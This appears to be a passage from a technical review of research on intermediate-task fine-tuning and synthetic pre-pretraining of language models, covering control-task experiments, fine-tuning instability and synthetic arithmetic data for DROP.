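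*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) fine-tuned small language models to choose among listed options. A model with 0.6 billion weights raised its score from 22.2% to 60.5% on Banking77, where it must sort customers' messages into 77 categories, partly because it learned to answer in the required format. A model with 4 billion weights could already answer in that format, and fine-tuning improved it only in the business areas that the training data covered.

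### Size of the intermediate set

Phang and colleagues suggested choosing an intermediate task with a lot of data. Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested this by training on subsets of the data from five intermediate tasks, and found that the amount of data had no substantial, consistent effect on target performance.

Vu and colleagues found that cutting the intermediate set to 1,000 examples shrank the gains considerably (their Table 1). MNLI before RTE is an extreme case. With 1,000 RTE examples, BERT scored 54.7 with no intermediate stage, 55.5 after training on 1,000 MNLI examples, and 72.8 after training on all 393,000.

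Both findings could be right if gains level off somewhere above 1,000 examples. The studies also used different models and mostly different targets, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Size is a poor guide to choosing an intermediate task, and the two groups largely agree on this. MNLI and QQP are almost equally large, but in the RoBERTa study MNLI helped slightly and QQP did great harm. CommonsenseQA was the smallest of the 11 intermediate tasks and came third. Vu and colleagues found that when targets had all their data, MNLI or SNLI was the best intermediate task for seven of the 11 classification targets. With 1,000 target examples, that number fell to four, as smaller but more closely related datasets did better. The small STS dataset was best for both paraphrase tasks.

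### Similarity of task and format

Intermediate tasks usually helped most when they were of the same class as the target. With 1,000 target examples, the best question-answering task raised scores on question-answering targets by 63.3% on average, compared with 36.8% for the best classification task and 39.2% for the best word-labelling task. The relative difference was larger for word-labelling targets, which gained 20.9% from their own class, 2.0% from classification and 5.3% from question answering.

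One exception is that when both tasks had only 1,000 examples, question answering helped classification targets more (37.3%) than other classification tasks did (23.7%). Vu and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the intermediate task also matters.

Even more oddly, they report that part-of-speech tagging greatly improved results on DROP, a question-answering task that often requires arithmetic, when DROP's training data were limited. But with full data, normal fine-tuning scored 22.4, while training only the output layer of a frozen BERT scored 54.1. Since the model that learned less scored higher, the large gain from tagging may mean that the intermediate stage kept the model from learning the task.

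In *LLM-as-Jev*, fine-tuning transferred well only when the training data matched the new task in both format and input length. Adding more training data did not make up for a mismatch. SocialIQA's poor result shows that a matching format does not guarantee a gain.

### Order when several tasks are chained

A model can go through several intermediate tasks in a row. *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on program code, on four software tasks: repairing bugs, translating between Java and C#, finding programs that do the same thing (clone detection), and spotting vulnerable functions (defect detection). The study covered all 60 possible chains of two to four tasks and tested each one with ten different splits of the data.

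Eleven chains did significantly better than training on the last task alone, 33 did significantly worse, and 16 showed no significant difference. All 11 that did better ended in translation and included repair. Training on repair directly before translation raised the translation score from 70.9 to 74.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference answer. The reverse order lowered the repair score from 79.6 to 76.8. No chain improved clone or defect detection.

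The results are more informative about which task comes last than about how to order the earlier ones. Translation scored between 73.9 and 75.1 regardless of where repair came in the chain. Translation harmed repair slightly less when more tasks separated them. Repair scored 76.8 to 77.7 when it came immediately after translation, 77.8 to 78.0 with one task in between, and 78.1 with two.

Chen and colleagues point out that the repair and translation datasets share many operators and have similar meanings according to CodeBERT's representations. But similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why one order helps and the other harms. Another possible explanation is the decoder, the part of the network that writes the output. Both tasks need one, and in chains with both, the decoder trained on the first task became the starting point for the second. Translation has only 11,500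 examples, so it would benefit from a decoder already trained on 122,000 repair examples, while repair has enough data to train its own. Giving each task a fresh decoder would show how much of the gain comes from reusing the decoder.

Long chains of intermediate tasks may also bring diminishing returns. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) fine-tuned language models on mental health, emotion and sentiment detection in sequence. Early stages improved the later tasks considerably, but sentiment detection soon stopped improving, and emotion detection got slightly worse after the sentiment stage.

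### Joint or sequential training

Weller and colleagues' rule is to train jointly when the target dataset is smaller than the other dataset and sequentially when it is larger. They derived the rule from GLUE tasks that differ in many ways besides size, so they also tested it on one pair, with QNLI as the target and between a third and three times as many MNLI examples as QNLI examples. Joint training improved relative to sequential training as the share of MNLI grew, and the two performed about equally when the datasets were the same size. The result held when they halved the QNLI dataset. Repeating the comparison of all GLUE pairs with BERT also gave similar results.

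They don't know why the rule works. One suggestion is that a large intermediate task moves the weights too far for a small target to make good use of them, while a small one provides a gentle head start. Three of the four exceptions to the rule had the paraphrase task MRPC as their target, which they also couldn't explain.

Averaged over all pairs, joint training scored 77.3 and sequential training 75.8, but the uninformative WNLI accounts for 1.2 points of the 1.5-point gap. Choosing the method by the size rule gave 78.3, and training on all nine tasks at once gave 73.3. The rule only ranks the two methods, so following it does not guarantee a better score than training on the target alone. The choice of partner can matter far more than the choice of method. On RTE, sequential training averaged 61.9 and joint training 66.0, while the best combination of partner and method scored 76.0.

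### Transfer between tasks in large language models

Recent studies of large language models usually skip fine-tuning on the target task. They train a model on one task and test it directly on others, which is possible because these models generate text and need no new output layer for each task. The results show how training on one task affects a model's other abilities, but not how much of that effect would remain after fine-tuning on the target.

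Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, did this with Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples per dataset using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

| Trained on | GSM8K (school maths) | Magicoder (code) | MNLI | Flipkart (product reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) |
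|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 9.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| MetaMath (maths) | 45.0 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Magicoder | 19.2 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| MNLI | 9.3 | 20.6 | 83.5 | 5.9 | 53.5 |
| Flipkart | 14.6 | 21.8 | 36.3 | 92.7 | 77.2 |
| IMDB | 12.8 | 22.2 | 34.7 | 85.6 | 91.5 |

Training on code nearly doubled the maths score, but training on maths did not improve the code score. Training on Goat, a dataset of arithmetic problems, raised the GSM8K score by only 3.6 points, less than training on product reviews did. Krishna and colleagues think this is because Goat's answers are short, while GSM8K needs several written steps. The answers in Magicoder, a code dataset, are closer to that length. General similarity between the texts predicted little about whether training on one task would help with another. MNLI closely resembles MetaMath by their measures,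 yet training on MNLI did not change the maths score.

The balance of labels also mattered. Changing the Flipkart data so that half the reviews were negative lowered the score on IMDB from 77.2 to 57.8. Negative reviews on Flipkart tend to be longer, so the model may have learned to call long reviews negative, which doesn't work on IMDB.

Some of the most striking scores would probably change after a second stage of training on the target task. The model scored 5.9 on Flipkart after training on MNLI, which is far below chance and suggests that it was giving the wrong kind of answer. A little training on Flipkart would probably fix that. Its 85.6 on Flipkart after training on IMDB is also less impressive than it looks, because about 81% of the reviews are positive and always answering "positive" would score nearly as well.

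In that study, as in most, each task came with its own texts, so the effects of task and subject matter are hard to separate. Siboni and Rostami (2026) avoided this problem in *A helps B while B hurts A* by having a language model write eight types of exercise from the same 110 neuroscience papers. They fine-tuned Qwen3 and Mistral models 751 times on different mixtures of these types, most with 6,000 examples in total, and tested each model on the types missing from its mixture. They then used linear regression to estimate the effect of each type on each target, relative to an average type.

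On the 32-billion-weight Qwen3, including definitions in the training mix raised accuracy by 5.3 points on questions that combine several facts, but including those questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. In about half of the 28 pairs of task types, the effect of the first type on the second differed reliably from the reverse effect. The two effects had opposite signs in three pairs on Qwen3 and four on Mistral. Exercises in criticising a study's methods lowered accuracy on the multi-fact questions most, by 9.7 points. Without fine-tuning, the model answered 20% of those questions correctly. Training on all seven other types raised this only to 22%, but dropping the critiques and two other types raised it to 34%. The training budget was fixed, so each added type displaced examples of the others, and a type with a negative effect here might not do harm as a separate stage.

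Tasks may interfere with each other more when they use the same parts of the network. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. Training on one task generally lowered the score on the other, and the drop tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more components.

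It is unclear whether a good pairing for one model is good for another. Siboni and Rostami found that their estimates for Qwen3 and Mistral had a correlation of 0.88, and concluded that transfer is a property of the data. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on identical maths data by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* and found that some pairings helped every model, while the effects of others varied widely. Pre-training may account for part of the variation. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), maths, code and science improved after training on other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation and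 questions about tables, which are rarer in pre-training data, improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. Which pairings work can also depend on subject matter. When Siboni and Rostami repeated their experiment on abstracts about cancer immunotherapy, with far less data, the correlation between the new and old estimates was below 0.55.

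## Must the intermediate task teach the skill the target needs?

Control tasks are better evidence than lists of good and bad pairs for whether an intermediate task helps by teaching a skill the target needs. Two tasks that share a skill, as MNLI and RTE share the judgement of entailment, usually have other things in common too, so a list can't show whether the skill explains the gain. Researchers instead take an intermediate task that works, remove the skill that supposedly makes it work, and check whether the gain disappears.

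The three main explanations of the gains each predict a different result for a control task. If the intermediate stage teaches a skill, such as common sense, the control should help much less than the original task, and more intermediate data should help until the model has mastered the skill.

The intermediate stage might instead adapt the model to the form of a classification task, as Phang and colleagues suggested for GPT. Nearly any labelled task would train the model to combine the meaning of a whole text into one representation and make a single decision from it. If so, a control task in the same format should help about as much as the original, and a few thousand examples should be enough.

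Or the intermediate stage may simply give later training a better starting point, so that fewer runs fail. If so, the control should raise the average score but hardly change the best run's score. The gain should also shrink when researchers make training more reliable by other means, such as better optimiser settings. These explanations are compatible, and different ones may hold for different pairs of tasks.

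### HellaSwag without its premises

HellaSwag was one of the most helpful intermediate tasks for RoBERTa-large in the 2020 study by Pruksachatkun and colleagues, who attributed this to the complex reasoning it requires. Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, tested that explanation on the same model. In HellaSwag, the model reads a premise describing an event and picks the real continuation from four options, three of which a language model wrote. Chang and Lu deleted the premises, so the model saw only the four endings and just had to find the one that a machine had not written.

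They built a second control from Wikipedia, which was already in RoBERTa's pre-training data. They cut each sentence in half, kept the second half as the right answer, and used GPT-2 to generate three false continuations of the first half. This gave them 30,000 examples with no particular focus on everyday events.

The targets were RTE, WiC (whether a word has the same sense in two sentences), SocialIQA, MedNLI (entailment in clinical notes) and WinoGrande (which of two nouns fills a blank). Chang and Lu used three of WinoGrande's several training set sizes. They trained every pair of intermediate and target task 36 times, once for each combination of three learning rates (the size of each weight change), three batch sizes (the number of examples per change), two warm-up settings and two random seeds.

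Fine-tuning on HellaSwag first generally raised the average and best scores and made degenerate runs much rarer. The best RTE run rose from 85.6 to 88.4, a gain of about eight correct answers on RTE's small development set, and the best WiC run rose from 71.8 to 73.7. Both controls were competitive with HellaSwag on every target, including SocialIQA and MedNLI, which need social and medical knowledge that neither control supplies.

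RoBERTa seems to have relied on more than common sense in HellaSwag itself. A model trained on the full task scored 84.8% on the development set. It still scored 65.0% when Chang and Lu removed the premises at test time, while guessing would score 25%. The same model scored 75.3% on the Wikipedia task without any training on it.

The gains therefore don't depend on common sense, but they may still depend on a broader skill that the controls also use. Spotting machine-written text may require judging whether a passage makes sense, and the Wikipedia task keeps the first half of the sentence, so the model can check whether an ending fits it. Chang and Lu concede that the controls arguably still involve some reasoning.

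The amount of data needed fits the format explanation better. Training on only 2,000 HellaSwag examples without premises gave noticeable gains on RTE, WiC and the middle-sized WinoGrande. MNLI seems to work differently, since Vu and colleagues found that BERT gained almost nothing on RTE from 1,000 MNLI examples but a great deal from the full set. The comparison is loose because the models differed, but a model that was only learning to classify should not need hundreds of thousands of examples.

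### Tasks with the right form that still do harm

If only format mattered, any classification task should help. Chang and Lu tried two more, the grammaticality task CoLA and a version of HellaSwag with the words in its false endings shuffled. The second is similar to the word-swap task that lowered BERT's scores in 2018. The table gives the change in points for the average and the best of the 36 runs.

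| Intermediate task | MedNLI, average / best | WiC, average / best | WinoGrande (2,500 examples), average / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +1.3 / +0.2 | +3.9 / −0.3 | −1.6 / −3.8 |
| Shuffled endings | +1.4 / 0.0 | +2.8 / −0.9 | −1.7 / −3.5 |

Both tasks raised the average on MedNLI and WiC without meaningfully improving the best run, and both lowered the average and the best run on WinoGrande. Chang and Lu suspect, but did not test, that a useful task trains the model to summarise the meaning of a text, while CoLA and shuffled endings push it towards specific rules about form. This would explain why a model benefits from learning to detect fluent machine text but not scrambled text, which it could detect from a few neighbouring words.

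WiC has two equally common answers, so a failed run scores about 50. If good runs score about 70, preventing seven of the 36 runs from failing would raise the average by 3.9 points without improving the good runs. The starting-point explanation predicts this kind of gain, and preventing failures may be all that CoLA does for WiC.

Someone who trains once with default settings can expect roughly the average result, while someone who tries many settings and keeps the best model can expect roughly the best run. The average depends on which settings Chang and Lu included. They used only two seeds, so most of the variation between their 36 runs comes from the settings. Including more unsuitable learning rates would produce more failures for an intermediate stage to prevent.

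With 160 training examples, the smallest of the three WinoGrande sizes, plain RoBERTa learned almost nothing, and an intermediate stage raised both the average and the best score. With more examples, the gain in the best score shrank, but the gain in the average stayed large, mainly because plain RoBERTa still had a few degenerate runs.

### Why do some fine-tuning runs fail?

The starting-point explanation works only if ordinary fine-tuning has a problem that a better start could prevent. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that neither forgetting nor small datasets, the causes given in earlier papers, made fine-tuning unstable.

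Mosbach and colleagues first compared three failed and three successful runs of BERT-large on RTE. The failed models had become worse at BERT's original task of filling in hidden words, as expected from forgetting, but restoring the pre-trained weights in roughly the top 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover that ability. The failed models had not learned RTE either, since their training loss stayed near 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving both labels equal probability. Forgetting normally happens when a network learns something new, but these models had forgotten without learning, so the researchers concluded that the failure caused the forgetting.

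They then cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would take, only one of the 75 runs failed. The smaller datasets still gave lower scores, but the failures came from too few training steps.

Vanishing gradients caused the failures. The gradient determines how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and it passes down through the network from the output layer. In failed runs it was close to zero in the lower layers throughout training, so only the top layers changed. In a successful run it was also small at first but began to grow after about 70 steps.

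One cause was a detail in how people trained BERT. The usual optimiser, Adam, sets its step size from running averages that start at zero and are unreliable early on. Its designers included a correction that multiplies the step size at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

This correction factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. BERT's standard recipe left the correction out, so its early steps were three to six times larger than they would have been with it. Three passes through RTE take only about 470 steps, which leaves little time to recover from a bad start.

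Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The scores below come from 25 seeds per task.

| BERT-large, no intermediate stage | RTE, average / best | MRPC, average / best | CoLA, average / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 50.9 / 67.5 | 84.0 / 91.2 | 45.6 / 64.6 |
| Correction and longer training | 67.3 / 71.1 | 90.3 / 91.7 | 62.1 / 65.3 |

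The longer recipe raised the average by 6 to 17 points and the best run by at most 3.6, with no new data. An intermediate stage that only prevents failed runs would produce the same pattern, and the longer recipe does so with fewer resources. When plain RoBERTa failed to learn from 160 WinoGrande examples, its training loss stayed nearly constant, as in the failed BERT runs. Chang and Lu did not try the longer recipe, so it is unclear how much their controls would add to it.

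Zhang and colleagues had corrected the same optimiser fault when they measured their 12-point gain from training on MNLI before RTE, so the gain can't come from rescuing runs that the fault had spoiled. This and the amount of MNLI data that the gain requires make the pair the best case for a transferred skill. Mosbach and colleagues also found that runs with almost the same training loss could differ noticeably on the development set, so even when training is reliable, a different starting point could change how well a successful model generalises.

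### Removing duplicates instead of reading

Starting from random weights is a more extreme test, because any benefit must come from the added stage. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, trained T5-small, a network with 60 million weights, on synthetic tasks alone and then fine-tuned it on six targets: news summarisation, reading comprehension, translation between programming languages, predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction, and two tasks that turn questions or commands into formal queries.

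For each target, they calculated how much of the benefit of ordinary pre-training the synthetic stage recovered:

share recovered = (score after synthetic stage − score from random weights) / (score after ordinary pre-training − score from random weights)

The table averages this share over the six targets.

| Starting point | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Random weights, with one setting lowered throughout | 21% |
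| Random weights with the statistics of a Set-trained model | 39% |
| Identity: copy the input | 46% |
| Set: copy the input without duplicates | 65% |
| LIME: three tasks modelled on types of reasoning | 67% |
| 10,000 training steps on Wikipedia | 77% |

In the Set task, the model removes repeated symbols, turning "a a c b a b" into "a c b". Although the symbols have no meaning, training on this task worked almost as well as training on LIME, which was designed around deduction, induction and abduction.

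Wu and colleagues then tested how much of the benefit came from the size of the weights rather than their arrangement. They filled a new network with random numbers, matching the mean and standard deviation of each block of weights in the Set-trained model. The new network kept nothing the model had learned about removing duplicates, but it still got 39% of the benefit of ordinary pre-training. They got 21% by lowering a single number that scales the input to every attention layer, the part of the network that lets each position in a text draw on other positions. T5 normally starts this number at 1.0, and synthetic training had brought it below 0.4 in most layers. On summarisation, setting it to 0.2 raised the score from 18.9 to 28.2, more than halfway to the ordinary pre-trained model's 35.8.

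These numbers support the starting-point explanation for untrained networks, but they don't carry over to a model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already been trained on billions of words. Such a model is at 100% on this scale before the intermediate stage begins. Its weights already have a suitable size, so the intermediate stage has no bad default to repair, and replacing the weights with random numbers of the same spread would destroy what the model has learned. Pretraining has also given it ample practice at copying and at tracking repeated words.

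Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the target. Set recovered 82% of the benefit on summarisation, which involves a lot of copying, but about half on reading comprehension, where it scored 48.3 against 77.5 for ordinary pre-training. Training for 10,000 steps on Wikipedia did better than 10,000 steps on Set or 30,000 on LIME, even on the programming and chemistry targets. Wu and colleagues saw no evidence that synthetic data saved computation.

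### The case that abstract data leave something lasting

By 2026, the debate had shifted to pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on synthetic data before any ordinary text. The question is whether the model retains anything useful from the synthetic data after training on ordinary text.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) reported that first training models on data from simple algorithms, such as removing duplicates, sorting, or merging two lists, lowered their later loss on web text, code and mathematics. This step used two to four million tokens, a few tenths of a percent of the training data or less. The models then needed 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without it. The benefit also appeared in models with up to 1.3 billion weights, and it persisted after fine-tuning on tasks such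 as GLUE.

They also tested whether the gains came only from better-sized weights. When they shuffled the trained weights within each layer of small two-layer networks, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement, most of the benefit on algorithmic tasks disappeared. Shuffling the symbols in the synthetic data had the same effect. On one of the algorithmic tasks, finding a value in a list of 30 labelled items, a network first trained on matching brackets got 98% right, compared with about 10% for an untrained one.

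Other evidence suggests that weight size accounts for part of the benefit on some tasks. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling the weights eliminated the gain on retrieval and addition but left some of it on sorting and language modelling. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that random weights with matched magnitudes kept some of the benefit of training on a simulated stack memory, but fell far short of the intact weights' almost perfect accuracy. It is therefore plausible that the 39% Wu and colleagues found holds for language tasks, and that the rest of the benefit depends on the learned arrangement of the weights.

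### The case against a separate synthetic stage

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports one of the largest gains. A cellular automaton is a grid of coloured cells that each change at every step according to their neighbours. In the neural version, a random network supplies the rule, and the language model has to predict how the grid will evolve. This training lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by up to 6% and made later training up to 1.6 times faster.

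Stern and colleagues repeated one of these experiments in October 2026, with a 400-million-weight model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. Under the original settings, synthetic training improved the model by 5.4%. They then reduced the spread of the initial token embeddings (the weights that represent each token) from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model without synthetic training by 9.0%, and the models with and without synthetic training became indistinguishable. They did not search again for the best amount of synthetic data under the new setting, so the test shows that the original baseline was weak but does not rule out a benefit from training on automata.

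In a broader search with a 336-million-weight model, they tuned the initialisation and training settings for every method. Their gains with 50 or 100 million tokens of text remained after this tuning. With 1 billion tokens, the gain disappeared under the best initialisation but remained under the other two.

At equal computation, the synthetic stage didn't help, even compared with rereading the same 100 million tokens many times, though the differences were tiny. At one budget, the loss was 0.9794 bits per byte with no synthetic data, 0.9803 with 1% of computation spent on automata, and 0.9830 with 5%. The synthetic stage also didn't help an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, either in its loss or on a collection of 22 benchmarks.

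They also found that models began to get worse at predicting automata, brackets and computer code as soon as training switched to ordinary text. Putting the same material into every batch, at 5% of the total, prevented this forgetting but did not significantly improve performance on ordinary text.

A model that forgets the exercise may still retain some of what it learned from it. Stern and colleagues answer this objection with the code result. Ordinary text contains many of the same tokens as code, so they would expect performance on code to decline less if the general benefits of code training had survived. This answer is only partly convincing, because a model could lose its knowledge of programming syntax and still keep a general way of looking things up earlier in a text.

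*What Survives the Reset* is a title that fits this objection well, and the experiment behind it isolates such a mechanism.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) gave models early training on natural language, reset the parts tied to particular tokens, and trained them again. Most of the benefit of the early training came from an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. After 30 million words of the second training, a randomly initialized model given only this circuit had about 80% of the full gain. A hand-built circuit that contained no information about any language produced the full gain.

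This result makes it harder to distinguish a skill from a starting point. The circuit performs a real computation, but every language model learns it from text anyway. As the ordinary models formed their own circuits, the advantage faded. By 300 million words, the best model that started on brackets was ahead of the one that started on natural language. That matches the gains that Stern and colleagues saw at 100 million tokens but not at 1 billion.

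### Gains at 100 billion tokens

The best evidence for a lasting benefit comes from a larger experiment by Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. Their main synthetic task used brackets of many types that may cross one another, as in ([)]. They tested it with three model sizes and four text mixtures, and nine of the 12 combinations gained at least 0.6 points on the average of ten benchmarks.

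The control replaced the brackets with an equal number of training steps on ordinary text. It changed the average by no more than 0.4 points at any model size, and brackets beat it in 10 of the 12 combinations. In longer runs with 3 billion weights, the gain from brackets was still 1.2 to 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens. On one mixture, the bracket-trained model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary one scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket stage took about as much compute as training on 1 billion tokens, so it would have saved many times the compute it used.

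Yamaguchi and colleagues found little support for earlier researchers' suggestion that brackets teach something like grammar, which also has nested structure. Scores on a grammar test rose reliably in only one of the 12 combinations. In all 12, models became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, and in seven the improvement was reliable. Mathematics is also full of nested structure, but raising its share of the text from 1.3% to 17% did not change the benefit. The useful skill seems to be looking up an earlier position.

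| Study | Largest model | Most ordinary text | Did the initialisation vary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.3 billion weights | 10.5 billion tokens | No, but they shuffled trained weights | Lower loss, better fine-tuned scores |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 100 billion tokens | No | Benchmark gains of about 0.6 to 1.6 points |
| Stern and colleagues | 881 million weights | 50 billion tokens | Yes, in the experiments with added computation | No gain at equal computation |

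Stern and colleagues can object that neither of the other groups gave the ordinary model a better initialisation. Shuffling trained weights shows that their arrangement matters to the warmed-up model, but an ordinary model with better initial weights might reach the same loss in a different way. Yamaguchi and colleagues' control also reset the optimiser between stages, which Stern and colleagues found harmful when both stages use ordinary text.

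Most of Yamaguchi and colleagues' results also come from single runs. They call a gain stable when it exceeds the variation between checkpoints, but checkpoints from one run share the same random start. Results from single runs can also change greatly during training. On one mixture, the difference in grammar scores between the two models went from +3.1 points at 42 billion tokens to −15.5 at 100 billion.

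Defenders of the synthetic stage can reply that Stern and colleagues looked mainly at loss, while the reported gains were on benchmarks that need information from earlier in a passage. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that their averages could hide narrower benefits. They also didn't test sorting, merging lists or removing duplicates. The smallest synthetic share they tried at fixed computation was 1%, several times what Jiang and colleagues recommend. The evidence for a large, general saving is weak, but a small lasting improvement in retrieval remains possible.

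### Does it help to resemble the target?

Chemistry allows a cleaner test of resemblance, because researchers can write molecules as strings with known rules. In the SMILES notation, parentheses mark branches and pairs of digits mark rings. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 44-million-parameter model on a synthetic task, then on 250,000 unlabelled molecules, and finally on a small labelled dataset. Only some of the synthetic tasks they tried imitated the notation.

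The table shows the change in error on Lipophilicity, a dataset of about 4,000 molecules labelled for how readily they dissolve in fat.

| Synthetic task | Resemblance to the notation | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | none obvious | −4.8% |
| Brackets that may cross | like ring digits | −3.5% |
| Distances in a random graph | written in SMILES | −1.7% |
| Nested brackets | like branch brackets | −1.3% |
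| Cellular automata | none obvious | −0.3% |

The tasks that resembled SMILES gave the biggest head start when training on molecules began, but their advantage shrank within a few passes through the data. Reversal, which has no obvious connection to chemistry, ended up best. A public model trained on about 100 million molecules had 5.35% less error than the baseline, and the benefit from reversal was almost as large.

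These results are tentative because they average only three seeds, and only reversal and crossing brackets had effects larger than the variation between seeds. Friedemann and colleagues also chose the difficulty and length of each synthetic task based on its performance on Lipophilicity. On a second dataset, reversal reduced the error by only 1.9%, and on a third, with 642 molecules, four of the five tasks increased it.

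When Friedemann and colleagues shuffled the order of tokens in the crossing-bracket data, the final error was 2.5% worse than with no synthetic stage, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit. A useful task apparently needs some structure for the model to learn, but that structure need not match the target's.

In simpler experiments without the molecule stage, more training on four of the five tasks helped at first, but the benefit fell as the model came close to solving them. At the largest training budgets, the model often did worse on the target task than one that started from random weights. Transferring only the attention layers usually slowed this decline, which suggests that the other layers had become too specialised to the intermediate task.

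Overtraining might also explain why results conflict on the task of removing duplicates. It was among the best tasks for Wu and colleagues and for Jiang and colleagues, but it lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points for Yamaguchi and colleagues. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the task fails because a model can solve it by keeping a record of the tokens it has seen, without looking up any particular position. But their synthetic stage used about 1 billion tokens, hundreds of times more than the 2 to 4 million that worked for Jiang and colleagues. No one has yet varied the length of the stage at that scale.

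## What does a synthetic task built for one target add?

A synthetic task built for one target can add more than 20 points when the model lacks a skill, such as arithmetic, for which a program can generate examples. The gains are smaller for broader targets, such as the GLUE tasks, and much of the improvement there seems to come from further training on ordinary data.

A control task separates the two effects, as in the HellaSwag experiments. Let S be the purpose-built task, and let C be a task of the same size and format without the special skill or subject matter. The transfer gain then splits into two parts:

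A(S→T) − A(T) = [A(C→T) − A(T)] + [A(S→T) − A(C→T)]

The first bracket measures the effect of any training in the right format, and the second measures the effect of the task's design. Few studies of purpose-built tasks include a proper C, but most report some result that can partly substitute for it.

### Designing the task

Suppose the target is DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. One passage gives the founding years of two art galleries, 2007 and 2008, and the question asks how many years later the second one opened. The answer, 1, does not appear in the passage. A designer of a synthetic task for DROP would proceed roughly as follows.

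1. Find the missing skill by sorting the model's errors by type. Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020), in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, fine-tuned a BERT-based model on DROP alone. It scored 67.3 when the answer was a stretch of text but 42.3 when it was a number. (These are F1 scores, which run to 100 and give credit for partly correct answers.)
2. Write a program that makes up questions needing that skill and calculates the answers.
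3. Match the output format. If the target requires the model to write numbers, choosing among four options is the wrong exercise.
4. Vary the wording, so that the model can't succeed by memorising one phrase.
5. Mix in some of the original pre-training task, so that the model doesn't forget how to read.

### Arithmetic for DROP

GenBERT, the model in that study, either copies its answer from the question or passage, or generates it one token at a time. After training on DROP alone it scored 49.3 overall, about 20 points below earlier models with built-in modules for counting and adding.

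Geva and colleagues generated two kinds of data. The first consists of a million expressions with no surrounding text, made from six templates. Some of their examples, with the answers worked out, are:

| Operation | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21 | −26025.14 |
| Largest value | largest(13.42, 115.5, 72.76) | 115.5 |
| Word with the smallest value | arg min(highish 137.1, sightliness 43.2) | sightliness |
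| Percentage | percent not sunbird :: sunbird 33.2%, defector 60.77%, molehill 6.03% | 66.8 |

The second kind consists of 2.5 million short reading questions. The program keeps a record of who has how many of what, writes a few sentences that change the record, and then asks about it. In one passage, Spain has 1,949 Polish families, 1,996 Japanese families and 77 Chinese families. When asked how many of the families are not Polish, the model should answer 2,073. The program has only 12 sentence templates, 13 question templates and a vocabulary of under 100 words, so the wording varies little.

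Small formatting details affected the results. The researchers split every number into its digits, and a version of GenBERT without this step failed to learn the expressions at all. Because the expressions are short, they would always occupy the first few input positions, and the model might learn to calculate only there. The researchers therefore moved them to random positions, which added 1.8 points on DROP.

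| Training before the target task | DROP, F1 | AddSub word problems, % correct | SQuAD, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 2.0 | 88.6 (plain BERT) |
| Expressions, without BERT's original task | 67.2 | not reported | 85.8 |
| Expressions | 68.2 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Passages | 67.8 | 10.4 | 88.2 |
| Expressions and passages | 72.3 | 22.8 | 88.6 |

The full recipe added 23 points on DROP. Either kind of data alone produced about four fifths of that gain, so their benefits largely overlap. The final model matched plain BERT on SQuAD, which needs no arithmetic, so ordinary reading comprehension didn't suffer. This depended on continuing to train the model to fill in hidden words. Without that training, scores fell by 2.3 points on SQuAD and 1.0 on DROP.

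### Arithmetic, or just practice at writing answers?

GenBERT generates text using weights from BERT, which was not trained to generate text. Part of the gain might therefore come from practice at generating any numbers, even copied ones. Geva and colleagues did not try a copying task, and the breakdown by answer type can't settle the question, because the answers that improved most, numbers (from 42.3 to 75.2), are also the ones GenBERT has to generate.

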